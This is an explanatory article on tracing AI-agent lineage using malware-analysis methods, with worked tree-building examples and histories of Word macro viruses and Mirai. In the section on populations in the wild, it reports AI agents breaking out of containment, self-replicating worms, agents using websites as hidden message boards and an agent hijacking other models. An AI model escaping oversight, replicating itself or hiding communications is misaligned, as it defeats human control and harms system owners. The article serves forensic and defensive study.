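# Tracing the lineage of AI agents with methods from malware analysis

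## How descent is inferred from code, and what can be compared in an AI agent

Malware lineage analysis reconstructs which malicious programs descend from which others. Malware writers usually alter an earlier program, copy parts of a rival's, or use a toolkit that generates many similar files, so analysts can look for descent by comparing shared code. Since at least 2005, when Karim and colleagues applied methods from evolutionary biology to the problem, some analysts have drawn their findings as a phylogenetic tree, a branching diagram of inferred descent in which branch length represents the amount of change.

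AI agents now pose a similar problem. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or sending requests to other machines. People copy agents, alter them and release new versions, much as they do with malware. But agents can also write code and edit files, including their own, so a line of agents could in principle change without human involvement.

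Suppose a company finds an intruding agent on one of its servers and removes it. Five weeks later, another company catches an agent that keeps its notes in the same odd format and tries the same tricks in the same order, but gets much further into the network. Each find is a sighting, meaning one observation of a program or agent. Somebody may have released a new version with a better model between the two sightings. Or the agents may belong to a population, a set of running agents related by copying, whose members had been changing themselves and passing on the changes. It is also possible that nothing changed, since models choose their actions partly at random and the same agent will look more capable against a target with weaker defenses. Responders need to know which explanation is right, because arresting the author stops new releases but does little against a population that no longer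 needs an author.

### The parts of an agent

An investigator might compare three parts of an agent: its weights, its harness and its agent files. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers and customers send it questions. The harness is the software around the model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as supplying the tools, processing their output before the model reads it, and controlling execution, for instance by cutting off a command that runs too long. The agent files are the prompts, memory and settings that distinguish an agent from others on the same model and harness. Pasquini and colleagues count an agent's instructions as part of the harness. This section separates them because two strangers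 who install the same harness share its code but not their prompts, and because a prompt or a memory file is the easiest thing for an agent to rewrite.

Copying an agent means getting these parts to run together somewhere else. One replication test in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* requires an agent to serve a set of weights and run an agent script on other machines, then checks whether the copy can do the same task.

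How much of this an investigator can see depends on the kind of access. A captured disk is the best case because it holds the harness code and agent files in readable form, though it may not hold the weights. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, points out that an AI worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. If it downloads them, a disk seized at the wrong moment may hold only the model's name and an address. If the attacker rents a closed model, the disk holds an account key but never the weights.

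Investigators sometimes don't need the disk because the attacker was careless. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, identified the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent) from session logs and configuration files the attacker had left exposed.

An investigator with access to an API, the interface through which programs send a model questions and receive its replies, can choose the questions. The replies yield a fingerprint, a measurable trait for recognising a model, harness or agent when it appears again, though a hidden prompt or an intervening harness may affect every reply. Server logs provide even less information, because they record only the requests that reached the machine and the commands that ran on it. The defender cannot see the agent's conversation or question its model, a position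 that Pasquini and colleagues call "blind and passive". The model, prompt and harness have all shaped each line of such a log, and the defender has to separate their effects.

Investigators can compare the agents caught five weeks apart only on the parts they hold from both sightings. If they have a disk from one company and a log from the other, they may have very little to compare. The parts can also have separate histories. For example, an old harness may be running new weights under a prompt that somebody copied from a forum. Each part then has its own lineage, or line of descent, so it is a mistake to look for a single ancestor of the whole agent.

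### From samples to a tree

The analyst first turns each sample into features. For a malware file, these might be its byte frequencies, text strings, imported functions, or the order of its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). This step is easier for biologists, who can align two DNA or protein sequences position by position and have tables of how readily one amino acid replaces another. Ghosh, Mills and Dorr, in *Phylogenetic-Inspired Probabilistic Model Abstraction in Detection of Malware Families* (2017), note that system calls do not map onto anything similar.

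Many analysts therefore skip the alignment and compute a single number, a distance, for every pair of samples. Ghosh and colleagues counted how often one system call followed another in a recorded run, turned the counts into probabilities, and measured how far the probabilities of two runs diverged. Among five runs, the distance was 0.141 for the closest pair and 5.561 for the most distant. *MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026), which checks a malware family tree against dates, converts each sample into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and takes the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The paper states that this assumes distance between embeddings approximates evolutionary divergence. Any tree built from distances depends on a similar assumption. If the features reflect which compiler the author used, for example, the tree will group samples by compiler instead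 of by descent.

The distances go into a square table, and an algorithm builds the tree from it. The samples become the leaves, and the inner nodes are inferred ancestors that nobody has observed.

The simplest algorithm in common use is UPGMA, the unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean. It treats every sample as a group of one, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group is left. The distance between groups X and Y is the average over all pairs with one member in each:

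d(X, Y) = (sum of d(x, y) for every x in X and y in Y) ÷ (size of X × size of Y)

UPGMA places each merger at a height of half that distance, so all the leaves are equally far from the root, the point taken as the common ancestor. This is correct only if every lineage changes at the same constant rate, an assumption biologists call a molecular clock. Under that assumption, a small distance always means a recent split.

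Neighbor-joining, which Saitou and Nei published in 1987, drops the clock. At each step it calculates for every pair

Q(i, j) = (r − 2) × d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j)

where r is the number of items still to be joined and R(i) is the sum of the distances from i to all the others. The pair with the lowest Q becomes a pair of neighbours, attached to a new inner node u. The branch from i to u has length

d(i, j) ÷ 2 + (R(i) − R(j)) ÷ (2 × (r − 2))

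and the branch from j takes the rest of d(i, j). The distance from u to any remaining item k is (d(i, k) + d(j, k) − d(i, j)) ÷ 2, and the procedure starts again with one item fewer.

### Four harnesses, two trees

An example small enough to work by hand shows how the algorithms differ. It has four variants of a harness, where a variant is a version that differs from a related one in code, text or weights. In the true history, an original harness split into two lines, one of which later split into A and B and the other into C and D. The owners of A and C made few changes, so each is one unit of change from its nearest branching point. B and D changed fast and are each six units from theirs. The two branching points are one unit apart. Adding the branch lengths between each pair of variants gives the distances below.

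| Pair | Distance | R(i) + R(j) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 18 + 28 = 46 | 14 − 46 = −32 |
| A and C | 3 | 18 + 18 = 36 | 6 − 36 = −30 |
| A and D | 8 | 18 + 28 = 46 | 16 − 46 = −30 |
| B and C | 8 | 28 + 18 = 46 | 16 − 46 = −30 |
| B and D | 13 | 28 + 28 = 56 | 26 − 56 = −30 |
| C and D | 7 | 18 + 28 = 46 | 14 − 46 = −32 |

UPGMA first joins A and C, because their distance of 3 is the smallest. This grouping is wrong, and no later step can undo it. A and C resemble each other only because neither has changed much since the original. B and D are each an average of 7.5 from the new group, so one of them joins next and the other last.

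Neighbor-joining finds its lowest value, −32, at the two true pairs, A with B and C with D. Subtracting the row totals makes these pairs score lowest. B is far from every other variant, so a distance of 7 between A and B is relatively short, whereas a distance of 3 between A and C is unremarkable because both are relatively close to the other variants. When A and B are joined, the formula gives A a branch of 7 ÷ 2 + (18 − 28) ÷ 4 = 1 and B a branch of 6. The new node then lies 2 from C and 7 from D, and the last round gives branches of 1 for C, 6 for D and 1 for the middle edge, which exactly recovers the tree that produced the distances.

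Real distances are noisier than these, but the weakness of UPGMA matters for agents. UPGMA assumes that all lineages change at the same rate, and a lineage that rewrites itself would probably change faster than related agents that nobody has modified. UPGMA may therefore group the wrong relatives together in the cases of most interest.

Neighbor-joining produces a tree with no root. The four-leaf tree has five edges, and the common ancestor could sit on any of them, so the same distances are consistent with five different histories. For example, if the root is on D's branch, D split off before the other three separated, but if it is on A's branch, A split off first.

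Analysts usually choose the root in one of two ways. Outgroup rooting needs a sample already known to be more distantly related than the rest, and places the root on the branch leading to it. Midpoint rooting places the root halfway along the longest path between any two leaves. Here that path runs 13 units from B to D, and its midpoint falls in the centre of the middle edge. This is the correct position because B and D happened to change equally fast. If D had changed by 12 units instead of 6, the midpoint would have fallen on D's own branch, and D, the fastest-changing variant, would have wrongly appeared to be the first to split off.

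### Similarity is not descent

A tree allows each sample only one parent, but software often has several. Two programs may share a large block of code because both authors used the same public library or builder toolkit, and an analyst who leaves that block in the comparison will wrongly group the programs as a family. Horizontal transfer, where a program takes material from a source other than its parent, is more troublesome. Ghosh and colleagues cite this as a reason methods from biology fit malware badly, since a sample can inherit fragments from several others. They add that malware trees lack a known root.

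In the four-harness example, copying a single module is enough to make neighbor-joining produce the wrong tree. Suppose B's owner takes a module from D, which reduces the distance between them from 13 to 9 and leaves the other five distances unchanged. Neighbor-joining now gives a Q of −28 to A with B, and −30 to both A with C and B with D. It therefore joins the wrong pairs, as UPGMA did before, even though its formula is working as designed. When distances fit a tree of four samples exactly, the two largest of the sums AB + CD, AC + BD and AD + BC are equal. The original sums are 14, 16 and 16, but after the copying they are 14, 12 and 16, so no tree fits them exactly. An analyst who sees this mismatch can draw a network, in which lines may rejoin, instead of a tree. However, ordinary measurement error also makes the two largest sums unequal, so the mismatch alone does not prove copying.

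Horizontal transfer may well be the norm for agents. Two unconnected criminals can download the same popular harness and open-weight model, and their agents will then be identical in nearly every byte. Only the small remainder, the agent files, could distinguish the two, and even those may contain prompts pasted from a public page. Horizontal transfer between models can also happen through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The second model acquires some of the first model's behavior without being a modified copy of it.

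The distance between two agents does not show which came first, because it is the same in both directions. With only two samples, the whole tree is a single line, and either agent may descend from the other, or both from a third that nobody has caught. Sighting dates are of limited help because they depend on when somebody looked, and an old variant can keep running for years after its descendants appear. Unlike in most biology, the ancestor may still be in circulation. If an analyst captures it, it will be at the end of a branch whose length is zero or close to zero, like A and C in the example.

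Some measures do give different values depending on the direction of comparison. Ghosh and colleagues also used one of these, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. For one pair of runs, it was about 10.2 in one direction and 21.3 in the other. Such a gap shows only that one program often does things that the other rarely does, not which came first. A crude early version and a stripped-down late version could both differ from a fuller version in this way. Ghosh and colleagues considered only sibling relationships. Evidence of direction has to come from a known outside relative, a reliable creation date, or a leftover such as a setting for a tool that the agent no longer has.

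### Four causes of change

Even a correct, rooted tree records only that change took place along a branch. At least four things could have caused it.

Copying errors are unintended changes. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so these errors should be rare in weights. They are more likely in agent files if an agent sets up its successor by summarising its own instructions instead of duplicating the file, since a summary can drop or garble a line. Most copying errors will be harmful or have no effect. Change that accumulates without affecting survival or performance is called drift, and it can lengthen the branches of a tree without the agents improving.

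Human re-release means that a person made or launched the new variant. This is the default explanation for ordinary software. For the two agents in the example, it would only require that the owner swapped in a newer model and started again.

Selection, by contrast, only changes how common existing variants are, because some survive or spread better than others. Amalan and colleagues describe each advance in malware defence as a selective pressure. Both agents in the example might have existed from the beginning, with the weaker one more common until defenders removed most of its copies. Agents sighted later would then tend to be more capable, even though no single agent had improved.

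The remaining cause is agents' own edits. An agent might rewrite its prompt, add a tool to its harness, or train its weights further, and pass the result to its copies. Such an edit counts as self-improvement if it raises measured performance. Because an edit can also be useless, showing self-improvement requires both proving that the agent made the change and measuring the two versions on the same tasks.

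A change can also have more than one cause. A person may launch an agent with orders to revise its own prompt. An agent may notice that a laboratory has released a better open-weight model, then download it and switch to it. The second agent changed itself and got better, which meets the definition of self-improvement, but nearly all of the gain came from people who trained the model for other purposes. A population that improved only in this way would stop improving when the releases stopped. Keeping separate histories for the weights, the harness and the agent files would show where the gain came from, which a single tree for the whole agent would obscure.

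### Whether such populations exist in the wild

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population of agents outside the laboratory, meaning one whose copies keep finding machines to run on without human help. Laboratory worms exist, and *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts events outside the laboratory by type. Agents have broken into systems they had no permission to enter and out of the environments meant to contain them. Sourbut wrote in October that full escape was still hypothetical but perhaps near.

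The reported incidents fit that picture. In September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported that researchers had found traces of the company's agents on at least twelve more websites, which the agents had used as hidden message boards. These traces are sightings, but a message on a wiki cannot show that the agent that wrote it was keeping itself running. A case from October comes closer to showing this. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a malicious agent was searching the internet for exposed language models to hijack and recruiting other agents for cryptomining, the use of computing power to earn digital currency. But recruiting somebody else's agent is not self-copying, and mined currency usually goes to a person. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,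 was still describing a takeover of the internet by rogue agents as something that could happen, according to *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

Small AI models may soon be able to replicate themselves. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters (individual weights) or fewer could already complete many of the separate steps of replication, though they made mistakes when stringing them together. GLM-5.2, a larger model, and stronger models completed all the steps in sequence in a simplified test. At the historical rate of progress, small models would reach that level by the end of 2026. They could then spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes, with a doubling time of days and no central point at which to shut them off. Anthropic had so far found no fully uncontrolled program that replicates by itself, according to a Chinese news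 account of the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制* (2026). But agents were getting better at the individual steps and at passing their own adaptations on to later copies.

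## Word macro viruses: new variants that nobody wrote

In 1997 and 1998, the main source of new Word viruses was a fault in Word. People had written the original viruses, but Word sometimes damaged them while copying them, and many of the damaged copies still spread. The number of new variants was therefore a poor measure of how active virus writers were.

A macro is a small program that Word stores inside a document to automate a task. Word 6 macros were written in WordBasic, and Word ran some of them automatically, such as AutoOpen whenever a user opened the document. In a typical macro virus, AutoOpen copied the virus's macros into the global template, a settings file that Word loads every time it starts. From there, the virus could copy them into each clean document the user opened. Word itself did the copying, following a separate MacroCopy command from the virus for each macro.

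*Throwback Thursday* (Muttik, 1999) traced the fault to Word 6's copying routines. Any read or write error during copying could damage the new macro. For example, if a user removed a floppy disk too early, part of the copy would be garbage, and Word gave no warning.

Such damage would kill most viruses. Chess explains in *Mushy Mutating Macros* that a virus in machine code, the raw instructions that a processor runs, depends on almost every byte. Macro viruses tolerated damage far better, and Bontchev gives several reasons in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*. Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so damage to a line that rarely ran would rarely cause an error. Many virus writers also used the instruction On Error Resume Next, which made Word skip any line it could not run. They often pasted the same copying code into several macros, probably out of laziness, so the loss of one macro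 did not stop the virus. The copying commands took up only a few lines, so damage was unlikely to affect them directly.

According to *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), Word created thousands of macro virus variants by randomly corrupting existing ones. A damaged copy could easily survive as long as the one MacroCopy command it needed was intact.

### NPAD

NPAD is the virus with the most striking record of corruption. The security firm F-Secure listed it among the most common Word macro viruses. It contains the date March 1996 and the name of the Indonesian city of Bandung. The trade journal Virus Bulletin (1996) found that its single macro had eight subroutines. Five of them only scrolled a message across Word's status bar every 23rd time a document was opened.

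Chess counted over 70 variants of NPAD, almost all caused by corruption. About half of the virus's 100 lines belonged to its payload, the part that does something other than spread. The payload rarely ran, so the virus could still copy itself when those lines were damaged. By October 1999, Muttik put the number of variants at about 200 and attributed all but the original to corruption.

NPAD's design also makes human editing an unlikely explanation. Its macro was execute-only, a Word setting that encrypts the code and stops users from viewing or changing it. Virus Bulletin found that NPAD copied itself only from an encrypted macro, so anyone who decrypted and edited it would also have had to get around this check.

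The original may have had more than one source. Virus Bulletin noticed that the copying code had English names and tidy indentation, while the message code was messier and had apparently Indonesian names. The author may have added a message to somebody else's copying code, which would be a case of horizontal transfer. The difference in style is weak evidence for this, but none of the 200 variants can help settle the question because they all came later.

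### Viruses that lost or gained macros

Some variants arose when a virus lost a whole macro. Because of a bug, the Rapi virus failed to copy some of its macros when it spread through Word's Save command instead of Save As. The reduced set could still spread, but it almost immediately lost more macros. The third version was stable, with three of the original seven macros in an infected document. Researchers called this process devolution.

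Because Rapi's payload macro survived all three stages of devolution, one corruption of it in the full version could lead to three new variants. Separate lineages could also produce the same variant. Rapi.C devolved into a new variant, Rapi.C1. At the next stage, it lost the macros that distinguished it from Rapi.A and became Rapi.A2, which researchers already knew as a descendant of Rapi.A. An analyst with only a copy of Rapi.A2 could not tell which lineage had produced it.

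Users removed macros too. The Johnny virus included a macro called vGojohnny, which contained only a comment from the author. Chess points out that if a user found the name suspicious and deleted that macro, the virus would spread in a new form.

Viruses also picked up macros from elsewhere without anyone choosing what to copy, which is a form of horizontal transfer. Most viruses copied their macros by name, so if the template held another macro with the right name, the virus copied that one too. Some variants of the Showoff virus contained a macro from Rapi. Muttik reports that many viruses had picked up a macro from ScanProt, Microsoft's own tool against the Concept virus.

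### Deciding what counts as one virus

Once viruses could gain or lose macros, researchers needed a rule for telling them apart. Bontchev defined a macro virus as a set of one or more macros that can replicate recursively, meaning its copies can make further copies. Under this definition, two different sets are different viruses even if one contains the other.

An antivirus program could create a new virus by removing part of an old one. This happened with Dzt.A, which put two macros, FileSave and FileSaveAs, into the global template. If the template already contained Concept, Dzt.A overwrote Concept's FileSaveAs. A scanner that had no record of Dzt.A could then detect Concept and delete its macros by name, including the FileSaveAs from Dzt.A. The remaining FileSave macro could spread on its own, and researchers named it Dzt.B.

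Bontchev named two general forms of the problem after the colleagues who had raised them. Richard's Problem arises when two viruses have overlapping sets of macros. Suppose a scanner has a record of the virus {A1, B1, C1} and finds an unknown relative, {A2, B1, C2}. It recognises only B1 and removes it. If A2 and C2 can spread without B1, the scanner has created a third virus, {A2, C2}. Bontchev proposed removing a partial match like B1 only if the document contained no unidentified macros, and otherwise asking the user for a sample.

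Igor's Problem arises when one virus's set of macros contains another's. Suppose the known virus is {AutoOpen, Payload}, and an unknown one has the same two macros plus AutoClose and NewPayload. The scanner finds a perfect match for the known virus and removes those two macros, but the two left behind may still be a working virus. Bontchev had only partial solutions, such as deleting every macro in the document. An investigator who finds a known harness on a seized disk and looks no further could make the same mistake.

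The CAP virus forced Bontchev to revise the definition. All its copying code was in one macro, and the virus could still spread if the others were corrupt, missing or replaced. Bontchev thought it silly to call every combination a new variant, so he counted them all as one virus if they included the copying macro and at least one of the others that contained code. The number of variants in a family thus depended partly on how researchers defined a variant.

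### How Office 97 created variants

Office 97 replaced WordBasic with a different language, VBA5 (Visual Basic for Applications). When a user opened an old document, Word 97 automatically translated its macros, including those of any virus. Users could therefore create a new virus without knowing that the document had contained an old one.

In *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, Bontchev explains why researchers treated the translations, or upconverts, as new viruses. Word stored the two languages so differently that the byte patterns scanners used to find the old virus did not work on the new one. Bontchev writes that the two binary images have nothing in common, but the paper prints the start of one Concept macro before and after translation, and both extracts contain an identical comment by the virus's author. The comment did nothing in either version, but it is the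 clearest sign in those bytes that one came from the other.

Translation did not always preserve the number of variants. The same virus could translate into different programs on two computers if their users had chosen different tab widths. Researchers therefore ignored spacing and blank lines when they compared translated viruses, but this made three variants of the Wazzu virus (Q, W and AD) indistinguishable after translation.

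In practice, upconverts were uncommon. By July 1998, the 2,143 known WordBasic viruses had produced 94 upconverts, or less than 4.4%, and Bontchev wrote that random corruption produced variants much more often. The final release of Word 97 would not translate many of the most widespread viruses, and encrypted viruses could not spread after translation.

Some of the 94 were made deliberately. They came from viruses that were normally encrypted, so somebody must have translated an unencrypted copy. Bontchev's company once translated a few Excel viruses in its laboratory and added their names to the list of viruses its scanner could detect. The same translated viruses later turned up in a collection from a site where people swapped viruses. Bontchev concluded that the site's operator had probably seen the names and made the viruses missing from the collection.

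The upgrade to Office 97 also changed the usual cause of new variants. Corruption became very rare, but the built-in editor made viruses easy to alter, and Muttik identified users' edits as the most common source of variants. Even edits intended to disable a virus usually left it able to spread, so users could release a new variant without meaning to.

### Recording how a variant arose

People had to sort accidental changes from deliberate ones. Antivirus software could detect that a macro differed from the known version, but Chess notes that it could not distinguish random corruption from a new payload that somebody had written, so users were often told to send a copy to the vendor for analysis.

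Researchers recorded some of what they learned about variants in the names they gave them. The Computer Antivirus Researchers Organization (CARO) created its naming scheme in 1991, and Bontchev, who helped design it, has documented the rules. Viruses with similar code share a family name. One test of similarity compares two viruses by taking every code sequence of a fixed length (about 12 to 16 bytes) in one virus and calculating the share that also occurs in the other. It then repeats this in the opposite direction and averages the two results. Related viruses score above a threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, and unrelated ones usually score 0.05 or less.

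Within a family, each new variant gets the next free letter, from A to Z and then AA, AB and so on. The letters follow the order of discovery, so variant B need not descend from variant A.

| How the variant arose | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Word corrupted a copy | NPAD | New letter, as in WM/Npad.BV |
| The virus lost macros through its own copying | Rapi.A | Number after the letter: WM/Rapi.A1 |
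| A scanner removed a macro | Dzt.A | New letter: WM/Dzt.B |
| The virus lost macros but could regain them | Johnny | No new name |
| Word 97 translated the virus | Concept.A | New prefix: W97M/Concept.A |
| A person deliberately changed the code | Any family | New letter |

A new letter could therefore result from a disk fault, a scanner error or a deliberate rewrite. The numbers are more informative because they mark a natural loss, but they do not show the order of descent either. Rapi.A2 would have the same name whether it came directly from Rapi.A or through Rapi.A1.

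### Unused code as a baseline for drift

NPAD's 200 variants are evidence that a faulty copying routine altered one original, not that 200 authors wrote them. They also don't show that the virus got better at spreading. Iliopoulos and colleagues distinguish cryptic variation, which changes only how malware looks, from functional variation, which changes what it does. Cryptic changes are drift, since a cryptic variant normally spreads no better than its parent.

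If damage falls at random, the number of changes in comments and unused lines can serve as a baseline for how much change to expect from copying alone. An analyst can then check whether the working code has changed more or less than that. Biologists test for selection in the same way, by comparing functional with neutral changes.

Suppose Word damages one random line in each of 100 copies of a 100-line virus. Half of the lines are payload, and the virus needs every other line to spread. About 50 copies will survive, all with damage in the payload. Their copying code will look well preserved, but only because selection has removed the copies that were damaged there, without improving the rest.

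The baseline has to come from code that has no effect on survival. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a variant of the Windows virus CIH that escaped most scanners after random damage to a nonessential part of its code. The damage helped the virus survive without affecting how it worked. Damage to a payload can also help. NPAD's message alerted users to the infection, so a copy that could no longer display it may have lasted longer. Chess describes a similar case, in which a harmless macro happens to replace the one that displays a virus's message, and calls the result "classic evolution". Chess still expected people to write the most significant new viruses intentionally.

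For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to unused code would be text in a prompt or memory file that doesn't affect what the agent does. Such files probably tolerate copying errors at least as well as WordBasic did, since a model can usually follow an instruction with a few wrong words. But text with no effect would be harder to identify than unused code. Word ignored comments completely, while a model processes its whole prompt, and even a stray remark might change its behavior. An analyst would have to run the agent with and without a passage to see whether it has any effect.

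## Mirai: one source-code release and thousands of human-made variants

People deliberately made nearly every variant of Mirai, whereas NPAD's variants came from a copying fault. Mirai infects cheap Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as internet-connected cameras, home routers and video recorders. It searches for devices that still have their factory passwords and turns each one into a bot that runs commands from a control server. Whoever runs a network of these bots, called a botnet, can launch a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack by making them all send traffic to one target until it goes offline.

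According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, people at ProTraf Solutions developed Mirai in July 2016 and attacked rival hosts of Minecraft servers to sell the victims protection. On 30 September, a user called Anna-senpai, later confirmed as one of the creators, posted the source code on Hackforums. KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a security news site that Mirai had knocked offline that month, reported Anna-senpai's explanation that too many people were watching IoT malware and that the botnet had shrunk from 380,000 devices to about 300,000 as internet providers cleaned up. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, suspected another motive. Malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close, so that other people have it too and a copy on a suspect's computer is poor evidence that the suspect wrote it.

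Within three weeks of the code's release, somebody had used it against Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on to direct visitors to their servers. *Binary Analysis for Linux and IoT Malware* (Cozzi, 2020) examines 93,652 IoT malware samples collected from January 2015 onwards. Only 363 of them dated from before the Mirai outbreak. By 2018, about 7,800 new samples were arriving every month, though some of this growth came from researchers setting up more honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks).

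### Tracking variants by their settings

Analysts usually sorted Mirai variants by a name in the code, such as MASUTA or JOSHO, which new authors put in place of MIRAI. Liu and Wang (2018), in *Tracking Mirai variants*, considered this too coarse. They collected over 32,000 samples between August 2016 and May 2018 and extracted the settings, control server address, attack methods and password list. They automated this by emulating only the small pieces of code that load these data.

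Mirai encrypts its settings by combining each byte with four key bytes in turn, using the XOR operation. This is equivalent to using a single key byte, so there are only 256 possible keys. Liu and Wang could therefore try them all until readable text appeared, and they found 31 keys in use.

Liu and Wang argued that two variants would rarely share a key by chance, so a shared key pointed to shared code. This argument is reasonable for a single pair of variants but weaker for a large collection. If 20 authors each picked one of 256 keys at random, the chance that at least two would pick the same key is about 53%. The most common key, found in 4,755 samples, was the default, so sharing it shows only that nobody had changed it.

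Other settings can strengthen the case for a shared author. Three samples named Cult, OWARI and JOSHO had the same key, the same number of settings and nearly the same total size. They also contacted the same control server. This is the best evidence that one author or group was behind them, because anyone who copies the code also gets the key, but a new operator would normally need a different server.

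The attack methods provided a finer measure. Each attack function reads certain options from the operator's command, such as the packet size, and Liu and Wang used the list of options as the function's fingerprint. They then recorded which command number launched which attack. For example, command 10 launched a flood of web requests in the original Mirai but a different type of attack in a later variant. They found 126 such combinations and suggested treating each as a variant. The numbering is useful for tracing lineage because it does not affect how well an attack works, so unrelated authors have little reason to make the same changes.

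The original Mirai had a list of 62 username and password pairs. When a variant's author added a new pair, it was often to target another kind of device.

### Comparing the code of 93,652 samples

Cozzi's samples came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They included every Linux program submitted up to August 2018 that at least five products had flagged, except Android apps, shared libraries and programs for Intel and AMD processors. Antivirus products labeled half of the samples as Gafgyt, an older family, and 36% as Mirai.

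Cozzi first tried grouping the samples by 146 features, including file size, text strings and network traffic. The most successful combination split 13,391 Mirai samples into 654 groups, but the groups often reflected how someone compiled the program rather than which version it was. Behavior was even less useful because most Mirai variants took the same steps in the same order. They contacted their server, received addresses to scan, looked for victims and waited for a target. An investigator who has only an AI agent's activity log could face the same problem.

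Cozzi therefore compared the code itself, in six steps:

1. **Unpacking.** Some authors compress a program so that its code is unreadable until it runs. Cozzi unpacked 6,752 such samples, which all used versions of the same tool, UPX.
2. **Removing library code.** About 94% of the samples contained copies of standard libraries. Roughly half of the samples still included the names of their functions. Cozzi checked these against the names in two standard C libraries and discarded everything from the first two consecutive matches onwards.
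3. **Scoring similarity.** A tool called Diaphora gave each pair of functions a score from 0 to 1. Cozzi counted the matches above 0.5 and used 1 divided by that count as the distance between two samples.
4. **Limiting the comparisons.** The 36,574 samples for ARM processors alone would have required about 669 million comparisons. An algorithm called HNSW instead compared each new sample mainly with the neighbours of samples already found to be similar. This took about 244 comparisons per sample.
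5. **Naming more functions.** Samples that contained library code but no function names went in last. If one of their functions perfectly matched a named function, Cozzi gave it the same name. This added 595,039 names.
6. **Drawing the tree.** For each of six processor types, Cozzi drew a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the samples with the smallest total distance. Cozzi coloured it by antivirus label or by matching source code found online.

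The trees that Cozzi called phylogenetic are spanning trees, so every point is a captured sample and none is an inferred ancestor. Like neighbor-joining trees, they have no root. Linux programs do not record when they were compiled, so Cozzi dated samples by their first public discussion or VirusTotal submission, and considered similarity more important than which sample came first.

The distance measure also tends to place large programs closer together than small ones. Two programs that share 50 of their 200 functions are 1/50 apart, while two small programs that share all 20 of theirs are 1/20 apart. The larger pair would therefore look more closely related even though three quarters of its functions differ.

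### Why the genealogy was tangled

Malware authors copied code between families as well as within them. Gafgyt shared 115 functions with a similarity of at least 0.9 with Mirai, and 189 with Tsunami, another botnet family with public source code. Mirai and Tsunami shared 63. A Tsunami variant called Capsaicin included Mirai's code for choosing random addresses to attack, and other Tsunami variants included Mirai's scanner. VPNFilter, IoT malware that attackers used in targeted campaigns, shared no functions this similar with the three large families.

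The spanning trees left out most of this horizontal transfer, so Cozzi had to go back to the function comparisons to see it.

The borrowing also caused antivirus products to mislabel samples. Cozzi found 118 samples whose position in the tree did not fit their label. Of these, 62 had the wrong label and 56 had none. In one case, Tsunami samples contained functions borrowed from Mirai, and many products labeled them Gafgyt.

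To count variants, Cozzi grouped samples with the same set of function names. This produced 386 candidate variants of Mirai, 1,428 of Gafgyt and 210 of Tsunami. Because renaming one function was enough to create a new candidate, Cozzi checked the candidates against source code found online and could confirm 57 for Mirai, 140 for Gafgyt and 27 for Tsunami. Just over half of all samples partly matched this source code, but only 740 matched it completely. Cozzi concluded that many authors had started from leaked code and made their own changes.

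As with macro viruses, the count depends on the definition of a variant, though the two Mirai studies also used different samples.

| Study | What distinguishes a variant | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | Encryption key | 31 |
| Liu and Wang | Name and encryption key | 92 |
| Liu and Wang | Attack methods and their command numbers | 126 |
| Cozzi | Set of function names | 386 |
| Cozzi | Function names confirmed by source code | 57 |

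### Tracing a Gafgyt variant to its developer

Later work used embeddings to compare functions. In *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline* (2025), Jeon, Kim and Lim investigated x86, a Gafgyt variant they had found in January 2025. It contacted its server with the words "Joined RebirthReborn As", accepted six commands and could not spread by itself. The researchers decompiled it, converting the machine code back into something like source code, then turned each function into an embedding and searched for malware with similar functions.

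The search led from Rebirth Reborn to an earlier bot called Rebirth, then to two versions of a bot called Demon, and finally to early Gafgyt and Qbot samples. Four malicious functions differed between Rebirth Reborn and Demon v5, with similarity scores from 0.65 to 0.93, and the rest were identical. Such scores are less reliable if an author has deliberately obscured the code.

Jeon and colleagues started the search from x86, so their graph shows Demon v5, from 2018, as its child. They explain that the direction of a link does not represent time; the order came from public posts. A developer called Self-Rep-NeTiS published the source code of Demon v1 in September 2018 and of v5 in January 2019. The first Rebirth sample appeared on VirusTotal in 2020, and the developer was advertising Rebirth Reborn by 2021. This history matched the one inferred from the code.

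The researchers also found Self-Rep-NeTiS's signature in all the Demon and Rebirth samples and took this as strong evidence that the same person had developed both. But a signature stays in the code when someone else copies it. They found the same name in another variant, Batman QBOT, which combined some of the developer's attack code with the older Qbot. Its source code was circulating on a forum, so the name in a Batman sample shows where some of the code came from but not who was running the bot.

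### What source code adds

Analysts who work from source code avoid the errors that come from reconstructing a compiled program. In *MASCOT*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected 6,032 specimens of Windows malware source code from the code-sharing site GitHub. They built a genealogy from the 2,259 written in C or C++ and from C and C++ specimens in an older collection. Their genealogy can't be used to check the Mirai trees, because Mirai runs on Linux devices, but it shows what an analyst can learn from source code.

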